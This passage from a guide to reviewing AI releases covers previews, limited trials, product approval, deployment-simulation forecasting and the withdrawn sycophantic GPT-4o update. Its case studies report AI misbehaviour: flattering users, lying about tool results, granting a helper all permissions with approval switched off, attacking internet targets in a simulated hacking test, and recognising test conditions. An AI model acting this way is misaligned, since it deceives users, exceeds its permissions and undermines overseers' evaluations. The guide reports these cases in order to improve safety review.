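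*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* notes that the policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Such models include any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model meets this test, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes the risk analysis. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos on 7 April. This was on time only if it made that decision on or after 8 March, or if Mythos never met the test.

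There is a good case that it met the test from the beginning. Anthropic was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour review, later rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as higher than for previous models, and used the model extensively as an autonomous agent. But Anthropic still rated the risk as very low, which may not count as "significant", and using a model as an autonomous agent does not necessarily amount to large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company also did not yet know about the worst behaviour when the February report came out.

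*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* finds it unclear whether Anthropic broke the rule on internal use, but finds a stronger case that giving outside partners early access was a violation. That is a fair reading, because the policy does not define "significant" or say when the company has to make its decision. The 30 days begin only once Anthropic has decided, so it could postpone the deadline by not deciding. Either way, the February report described the risks of a weaker model than the one Anthropic's staff had just started to use.

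The post suggests requiring the decision before internal use begins. This would have added little work in February, because the team already had to write a recommendation for research leaders. The team could have recorded in it, with the date, whether the new model was in scope and why.

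## Reviewing previews and experimental releases

After testing a model with its own staff, a company usually wants outsiders to try it. It may call this stage a "beta", a "research preview" or an "experimental release". These terms have no agreed definitions. In ordinary software, a beta is a nearly finished product that outside users test for faults. With a research preview, an AI developer usually wants feedback and reserves the right to change or withdraw the model. An experimental release can be the same thing, or it can be a model that the developer doesn't consider reliable enough for a business to depend on.

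Even one company's definitions can change. Google's *Experimental models*, an older page for software developers, described experimental models as previews that were not for use in live products. All users could try them, and Google could swap one for another without notice. On Google's more recent list of models, previews are a separate category. Customers may use them in live products, usually with billing, and Google gives at least two weeks' notice before retiring one. Developers can also request the "latest" version of a model, which may be stable, preview or experimental, so a finished product could switch to an experimental model after two weeks' notice by email.

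These definitions deal with reliability, billing and notice. They don't cover how many people can use a model or how much harm it could do, so a reviewer should set the label aside and establish four facts about exposure.

| Fact to establish | Lower exposure | Higher exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | A fixed list | Anyone who signs up |
| Who they are | Trained staff at partner companies | The public, including children and criminals |
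| What the system can do | Answer questions in a chat window | Run commands, or help with serious crimes |
| Whether the developer can withdraw access | The model runs on the developer's servers | Users have their own copies of the parameters |

The review should still be as thorough as the most exposed answer requires. But the company can use the other answers to reduce the risk, for example by offering a model with dangerous abilities to fewer people.

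### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to August 2025

In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) introduced Google's "most intelligent AI model" with an experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published no model card with the release. Within days, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model without a model card | 0 |
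| 3 April | Google explains that the release is experimental | 9 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google publishes a longer card with details of specific evaluations | 34 |
| 29 August | 60 UK parliamentarians accuse Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments | 157 |

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes a model card at the production launch. This policy would be reasonable for a small trial, but Google had just given the model to all its free users. The policy also has no time limit, so a model that never reached production would never need a card. This can happen, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes that the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model.

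By 16 April, Google was calling the model a "preview", although it had not changed since March. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave benchmark scores from the March version, and Google later confirmed in an update that the card had described that version.

The first card was about six pages long. It reported that the model broke Google's content policies less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but gave no results for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make weapons. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing.

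PauseAI UK campaigns for a pause in AI development. The parliamentarians who signed its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever the company calls it. They asked Google DeepMind, where Hassabis is chief executive, to adopt that definition, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model.

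### Whether Google tested the model, reported the tests and kept its promises

The critics' complaints combine three questions that have different answers: whether Google tested the model properly, whether it reported the results on time, and whether it broke a commitment. Google could have tested the model properly and still reported late, and a late report does not necessarily break a commitment.

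Google very probably did some testing before release. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the company as saying it had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" by then. Assurance evaluations are tests by staff outside the team that built the model. The evidence that Google had tested for dangerous abilities by then is weaker. In the April card, Google listed these tests among the evaluations held "prior to release", but it gave no dates, and "release" may have meant the April preview. In the May update, Google removed the phrase "prior to release" and said that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence about Gemini 2.5.

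This confidence depended on a safety margin. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level of ability it considers critical. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. This avoids a lot of repeated testing, but the assumption fails if a model improves unusually fast between rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, so the assumption held, but it did pass the alert threshold for helping with major cyberattacks. It also solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new cybersecurity benchmark. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its safeguards. It began publishing such results about a month after the public started using the model.

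The critics are right about reporting. Transformer objected within days of the release that, without a card, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had done any safety evaluations. If the tests were complete on 25 March, Google could have published a one-page summary that day, even though a full report takes time to write and an experimental model may change before the report is finished. Google also said it would publish its more complete report once per model family. Bankston worried that this could leave out specialised versions, which may behave very differently from the original.

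The answer to the third question depends on the wording of three provisions in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

| Commitment | Google's conduct | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Reports internal tests before release; gave the UK AI Security Institute access only afterwards | Not proved, because the text leaves the use of outside evaluations to the company's judgment |
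| Publicly report abilities and limitations | Published its first card after 22 days | Unclear, because the text sets no deadline |
| Explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks | Did not answer journalists' questions about this in April; answered in August | Probably, for those months |

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* also calls the last of these the clearest violation. When Google finally answered TIME, it named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google says it is fulfilling the Seoul commitments. The commitments do not define deployment, which leaves room to argue that an experimental release doesn't count.

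An earlier promise leaves Google less room to exempt experimental releases. Google agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for all significant public releases more powerful than the industry's best existing models. The pledge, as Transformer quotes it, has no exception for experiments, and Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals.

Google took more care with Deep Think, an experimental reasoning mode for the same model. SecurityBrief Asia quotes the company's plan to offer Deep Think to trusted testers first, to allow extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice.

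### Why OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1

OpenAI also published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks, rather than that the release was experimental. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model that it had assessed. GPT-4o's risks had been below the company's threshold, and without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1's were too.

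OpenAI's reason would be good enough if it had shown that GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than a model it had already assessed. Showing that GPT-4.1 is weaker than the company's best model isn't enough, because the stronger model may have safeguards that the weaker one lacks, and scores in coding or mathematics are poor evidence of how readily a model will help somebody commit a crime. For a model like this, a reviewer can accept a short document that names the assessed model used for comparison, gives both models' results on the same dangerous-capability tests, and lists any differences in safeguards, tools and users.

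### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also used the word "preview" when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but it gave far fewer people access and published far more about the model. Only selected organisations that maintain important software could use it, and the terms restricted them to cybersecurity. Anthropic had already held the model back from most of its staff for a 24-hour review and had given outside groups, including government organisations, access for testing.

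| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Label at launch | Experimental | Preview |
| Users | Hundreds of millions within days | Selected partners |
| Permitted use | General | Defensive cybersecurity |
| Cyber ability | Passed an early alert threshold | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers |
| Could the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Yes |
| Safety document at launch | None | System card of about 245 pages |

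The partners could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic published a system card for the model, which it had never done before for a model it was not making generally available. The card included tests of ordinary conversation, although Anthropic considered them less relevant to such a small group of users.

A long system card does not prove that a release is safe, and its claims are harder to check when access is restricted, because few independent researchers can use the model. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi accepted Anthropic's account, partly because the company had demonstrated many bugs and major technology firms were cooperating, but was more worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had not identified the danger. Anthropic confirms that the policy did not require it to limit the release. A reviewer who checked only for compliance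 with the policy could therefore have approved a public launch.

Anthropic later split the line into a general version and a restricted one. Fortune reported the first public release of a Mythos-class model on 9 June 2026. The two versions need separate reviews even if they share most of their parameters, because the general version depends on safeguards that work against users the company doesn't know, while the restricted one depends more on how carefully the company chooses and supervises its partners. Tests of the April preview could not answer either question, because the company had not yet tried the new safeguards on the public.

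### Galactica, LLaMA and ChatGPT

Three releases from 2022 and 2023 show how an organisation can lose control of a trial. In November 2022, Meta put online a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model it had trained on scientific papers and textbooks to help researchers summarise and write about science. Users quickly got it to produce convincing nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down after three days, which it could do because it controlled the website. But it had also released the model's parameters, which remained available, so people could still use Galactica, though less easily.

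In February 2023, Meta began offering the parameters of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. The licence still gave Meta legal grounds to object to copies, but Meta could not retrieve them all. A reviewer should treat any release of parameters, even to a short list of people, as potentially permanent and public.

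OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview to collect feedback. It had a million users within five days and, by one widely quoted estimate, 100 million monthly users by January. OpenAI's staff had not expected such rapid growth. The company kept control of the model, so it could change or withdraw it, but calling the release a research preview did not limit how many people used it, and it became one of the most popular products in the world. A company that wants a small trial has to build the limit into its sign-up system.

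### How to run a limited release

A limited release should answer a question that the company couldn't answer by testing with its own staff. "See what users think" is too vague, because no result would end the trial. In the example below, the coding agent has passed its staff trial and is now going to a few customers.

| Decision | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Question | On customers' own software, does the agent cause a serious incident in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks? |
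| User cap | 200 named engineers at 20 companies, enforced by the sign-in system |
| Permissions | The agent works on a copy of the code, and a person approves each change |
| Monitoring | Software checks every task, and a named employee investigates alerts the same day |
| Stopping rule | Access pauses for everyone after one serious incident, or if the monitoring fails |
| Expiry date | Access ends automatically after 30 working days |

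The user cap should depend on how many incidents the company could handle if the agent turned out to be worse than expected. The staff trial suggested that fewer than about 0.001% of completions cause a serious incident. If a typical task takes 100 completions, up to 0.1% of tasks could involve one. If 200 engineers each gave the agent five tasks a day, there would be at most about one incident a day, which a small team could investigate. At the same rate of use, 100,000 users could have up to 500 incidents a day.

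The cap also has to allow enough tasks to answer the question. In 30 working days, the engineers would complete 30,000 tasks. If none of them caused a serious incident, the team could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, by the same calculation as for internal testing, provided the tasks are varied and the monitoring works. If the true rate were 0.1%, the team would have a 95% chance of seeing an incident within the first three days.

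This stopping rule is so strict that an agent that caused an incident in only 1 of every 100,000 tasks would have about a 26% chance of triggering it during the trial. The first incident should therefore lead to a pause and an investigation, not automatically to the end of the project. But the team should not simply resume the old count afterward. A repaired agent is a new version and needs a new trial. The team also should not swap in another checkpoint during the trial, as Google's older terms for experimental models allowed, because the results would then combine two models.

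The following documents should be ready before the first outside user gets access:

- a summary of the safety tests, with the checkpoint, the dates, the number of cases and the results for dangerous abilities
- the handover record, including the conditions that nobody has tested
- a notice telling participants about known failures, what data the company will keep and how to report a problem
- the names of any outside testers and the dates when they had access, or a statement that there were none
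- a plan for withdrawing access, which the team has tried out

For a trial with 200 engineers under contract, the company can give these documents to the participants and keep the withdrawal plan internal. If anyone can sign up, it should publish the test summary and the details of outside testers on the same day, whatever it calls the release. It should also publish a system card when a model may have reached a capability threshold, even if only a few partners can use it, because the model could affect people who never agreed to take part. EU rules on real-world testing may also require official approval and participants' consent for a trial of a high-risk system.

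The company needs a new decision before it raises the cap, adds a permission, admits a different kind of user or extends the expiry date. If the team wants an extension but can't name an open question, it should apply for approval as a product.

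## Approving a product and checking it after release

A limited release shows a company how its system behaves with a small number of known users, but a general release opens the system to strangers, who will use it in ways nobody planned. Before a general release, reviewers have to examine the product exactly as customers will receive it and decide how the company will notice a mistake and withdraw the product.

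### What a product review adds

The reviewer first needs to know who will use the product and what for. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that companies must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The coding agent's intended user is a professional engineer who reads each change before approving it. The reviewer should also plan for an engineer who approves everything unread, and for a criminal who uses the agent to attack other people's software. A staff trial is unlikely to include criminals, but a public service will attract some, and they can open hundreds of accounts and split a forbidden job into pieces that each look harmless.

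The team then has to test the whole system, including its instructions, tools and data. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran several models in simulated workplace applications, with and without a policy that told them when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data rose slightly. A safeguard's effect can vary widely between models, so a team that changes the model has to measure that effect again.

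Tests of the whole system also find faults outside the model. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations, running 100 conversations in under ten minutes. These tests revealed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software for reading such calls. They don't cover delays, lasting changes or side effects, because Nubank replaces any tool that could change something with a stand-in that returns invented answers. The bank therefore also evaluates its agents in live use.

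Support staff need to recognise a safety report among billing complaints and know whom to call. The company also needs a withdrawal plan that covers what the agent has already done, because switching off the main service might not stop a helper the agent has set up. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra for a helper that would run every hour to fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for its individual actions.

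### Which earlier results still count

The team can reuse an earlier test result if the test used the same checkpoint, safeguards and setting that customers will get. Otherwise it has to repeat the test or explain why the difference doesn't matter.

| Earlier result | Value for the product review | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities, tested without safeguards | Shows the least that this checkpoint can do | After more training, or with new tools |
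| Refusals and filters | Applies only to the combination tested | After any change to the model, filters or instructions |
| Incidents in the staff trial | Rough guide to ordinary failures, but not to misuse | With outside users, in a limited release |
| Incidents in the limited release | Good evidence for similar customers | For a new type of customer, language or permission |
| Security of the stored model | Applies while the storage stays the same | When copies move to other servers |
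| Findings from small research models | Tell testers where to look | Always, on the actual product |

The handover record should show which conditions nobody has tested, but the reviewer still has to check that each result belongs to the right version. For example, Apollo Research tested a "near-final" version of Astra. OpenAI also corrected some of Astra's published health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the tests wrongly.

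Results from a developer's own app may not apply to products that other companies build on the same model. Strauss and colleagues point out that many of the app's safeguards may be missing when other companies connect to the model directly, and that almost no published research examines how well those companies replace them.

### Forecasting problems by replaying real conversations

Safety testers often choose prompts because they are difficult. Such prompts can show that a model is capable of failing, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI developed a method called Deployment Simulation to estimate this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

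1. **Sample.** Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. **Replay.** Have the new model write the next response.
3. **Search.** Use automated auditing to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. **Forecast.** Fix the definition of each problem, then have a grading model count how often it occurs. If 12 of 100,000 replayed responses contain harassment, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
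5. **Check.** After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of problem. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine covered other misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

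They compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models fail. In 13 cases, both methods applied and the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the existing tests in 7 (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests could not show a change. The sample is small, and the gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with Deployment Simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

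The method also predicts actual rates. These are four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Problem | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

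The first forecast correctly predicted that the problem would triple, but the last was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the company's forecasts. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can reduce.

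Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 took much less work than Deployment Simulation and was about as accurate overall. Deployment Simulation beat this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It was more accurate than the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. Reviewers most need to know about these changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

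Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a real test, because the team made the others after it could have known the outcomes. Even the GPT-5.4 forecasts used a method the team had improved after the model's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

### What replayed conversations cannot predict

Conversations with an old product contain no requests for help with tools that did not exist yet, and a more capable model may attract different users and requests. People also change their behaviour in response to a system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, as an example of unintended uses that emerge only after release.

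OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that sent a billion messages a day could have nearly 5,000 such failures daily without the forecast showing any. The method replays only one response at a time, so it may miss harm that builds up over a long exchange. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

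Agents' tasks are harder to replay because the files and services they used may have changed since the original task. Running an untested model on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. For Astra, the company replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about internal use and warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety for customers, whose work differs.

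Models may be getting better at telling replayed conversations from real ones, which would weaken one advantage of the method. GPT-5.2 could hardly tell them apart, labelling 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed staff tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done.

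Outside reviewers can use a weaker version of the method without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates are still accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this sycophancy. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

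OpenAI had reviewed the update before launch. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the evidence.

| Evidence before launch | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none measured sycophancy | Supported launch |
| Safety tests | Mostly concerned malicious users | Could block a launch, but did not cover this problem |
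| Trial comparing versions with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Decided the matter |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was "slightly off" | OpenAI launched anyway |
| Research on emotional reliance | In progress | Not yet part of the launch process |

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating. If flattery won approval in training, it would probably win approval in the trial too, so the trial was not an independent check.

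OpenAI had other warnings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to Slashdot's summary of the same investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it after a trial showed that users kept coming back. The internal warning sounds firmer in this version than in OpenAI's account.

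OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours, so it was useful to have changed the instructions first.

OpenAI then changed its launch process so that problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality can block a launch, even if the measurements look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

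The case is a good argument for giving even small updates their own review. OpenAI expected this update to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes caused the problem in combination. A team that reviews only the individual changes will miss this kind of failure, so it also has to test the finished update against the version already in use.

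When an experienced tester says something feels wrong, the team can turn the objection into a measurement. For example, it could write 200 conversations in which a good adviser would disagree with the user, and count how often each version agrees. Such a review might take a day or two, and would have given OpenAI a number to weigh against the popularity figures.

Deployment Simulation might not have solved the problem. None of its 20 categories is specifically about sycophancy. The closest is probably emotional reliance, for which the forecast for GPT-5.4 was only a third of the real rate. The automated search for new problems might have found sycophancy, but only if the auditing model classified flattery as misbehaviour.

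### How little research follows products into use

OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance when the update went out, but their work had not reached the people who approved launches. Strauss and colleagues argue that researchers across the field give too little attention to AI in everyday use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five leading companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Universities contributed to 795 of these and companies to 383.

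The companies concentrated on work done before release, mainly alignment and testing. Only about 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with what happens after release. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination, and found them in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted 22 papers on behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion. None covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

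Strauss and colleagues' explanation is partly commercial. Companies have records of what users experience, but publishing a study of the harm could invite lawsuits or put off customers. Independent researchers have fewer reasons to keep quiet, but they have almost no data. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples and accredited auditors more data under confidentiality agreements. They also propose legal protection for companies that share.

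The counts are rough because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, each paper could go in only one category, and the search for high-risk subjects relied on keywords. The study also excludes system cards and unpublished company work, so it cannot show how much monitoring companies do. The complaint about public knowledge still holds, because unpublished work doesn't help a hospital or a small software firm that has to monitor its own product. Williams and colleagues did the kind of study that was missing, though only OpenAI could have done it with recent ChatGPT data.

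### How far evaluators trust their own tests

Model evaluators are cautious about what their results predict. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, explains that results vary more as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents. This is a problem for product reviewers, because the most realistic tests are also the hardest to interpret.

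A model's behaviour in tests can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after targets on the internet in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Customers will write both kinds of instruction, so neither rate alone is enough to predict how Astra will behave in use. Astra also often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

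Short testing periods make the problem worse. NPR reported that SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, disclosed that it had four business days with Astra, although at least 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. Apollo Research had three days in all. It found little misbehaviour, but in half of the samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

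Good benchmark scores do not guarantee good results in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

These evaluators still think testing is useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers test results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. A reviewer can rely on tests to reject a bad product or to compare two versions under the same conditions. Test results are much weaker support for a claim that a product will cause no serious harm among millions of users, so a company making that claim needs measurements from real use.

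### A release decision sheet

The company has to plan those measurements before release. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and exposure may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. For example, the company can't judge whether ten incidents are alarming or trivial without knowing whether the agent did a thousand tasks or a million.

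Customers also have to help check the product after release. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between developers, who watch for changes in the system's behaviour, and the organisations that adopt it, which check its effect on their users and working practices. If an approved change breaks a customer's payroll, for example, only that customer is likely to notice, so the contract should specify how to report such problems.

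Suppose the company wants to sell the coding agent to 5,000 engineers, who will give it 25,000 tasks a day. The limited release gave evidence that serious incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, but at this scale that could still mean two or three a day. The company therefore starts with 500 engineers, where the same rate would mean at most about one serious incident every four working days. If they complete 150,000 tasks over 60 working days without a serious incident, the rare-event calculation supports a rate below 1 in 50,000. At full scale that could still mean one every two days, so the sheet also requires backups.

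| Part of the sheet | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Product | Exact checkpoint, instructions, filters, tools and permissions; intended uses and foreseeable misuse |
| Evidence | Test results for this version; results of the limited release; a forecast rate for each known problem; a written answer to every tester's objection |
| Signatures | The product lead, as owner; a safety reviewer outside the product group, who can refuse; the support lead, who confirms that staff are ready; the executive who accepts the remaining risk |
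| Conditions | 500 engineers for 60 working days; a person approves each change; automatic backup before each task; the previous version stays ready to restore |
| Measurements | Daily counts of tasks, serious incidents, blocked actions, complaints and undone changes; a person reads 200 random tasks a week; the team compares forecasts with real rates after one week and after one month |

The second half of the sheet commits the company to a response before anyone has a reason to argue about it.

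| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent acts outside its permissions or exposes one customer's data to another, or the monitoring fails | Stop the service for everyone within 15 minutes |
| Any other serious incident | Pause the feature involved and investigate the same day |
| A known problem is at least twice as common as forecast, with 20 or more cases | Restore the previous version until the team can explain the difference |
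| Three testers, customers or support staff describe the same unmeasured problem | Add no new users until the team has built a test for it |
| The cause of a serious incident is still unknown after 10 working days, or a failure returns after a repair | Return the agent to research and classify the project again |
| The team wants to change the model, instructions, tools, permissions or type of customer | Complete a new sheet, reusing the results that still apply |

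The third response needs a minimum number of cases because small counts can easily double by chance. If the forecast implies one case in a week, two or more will turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. If it implies ten, the chance of seeing 20 or more is only about 0.3%. Some alarms may come from a bad forecast rather than a worse product. The team should investigate those too, because it relied on the same forecast when it approved the release.
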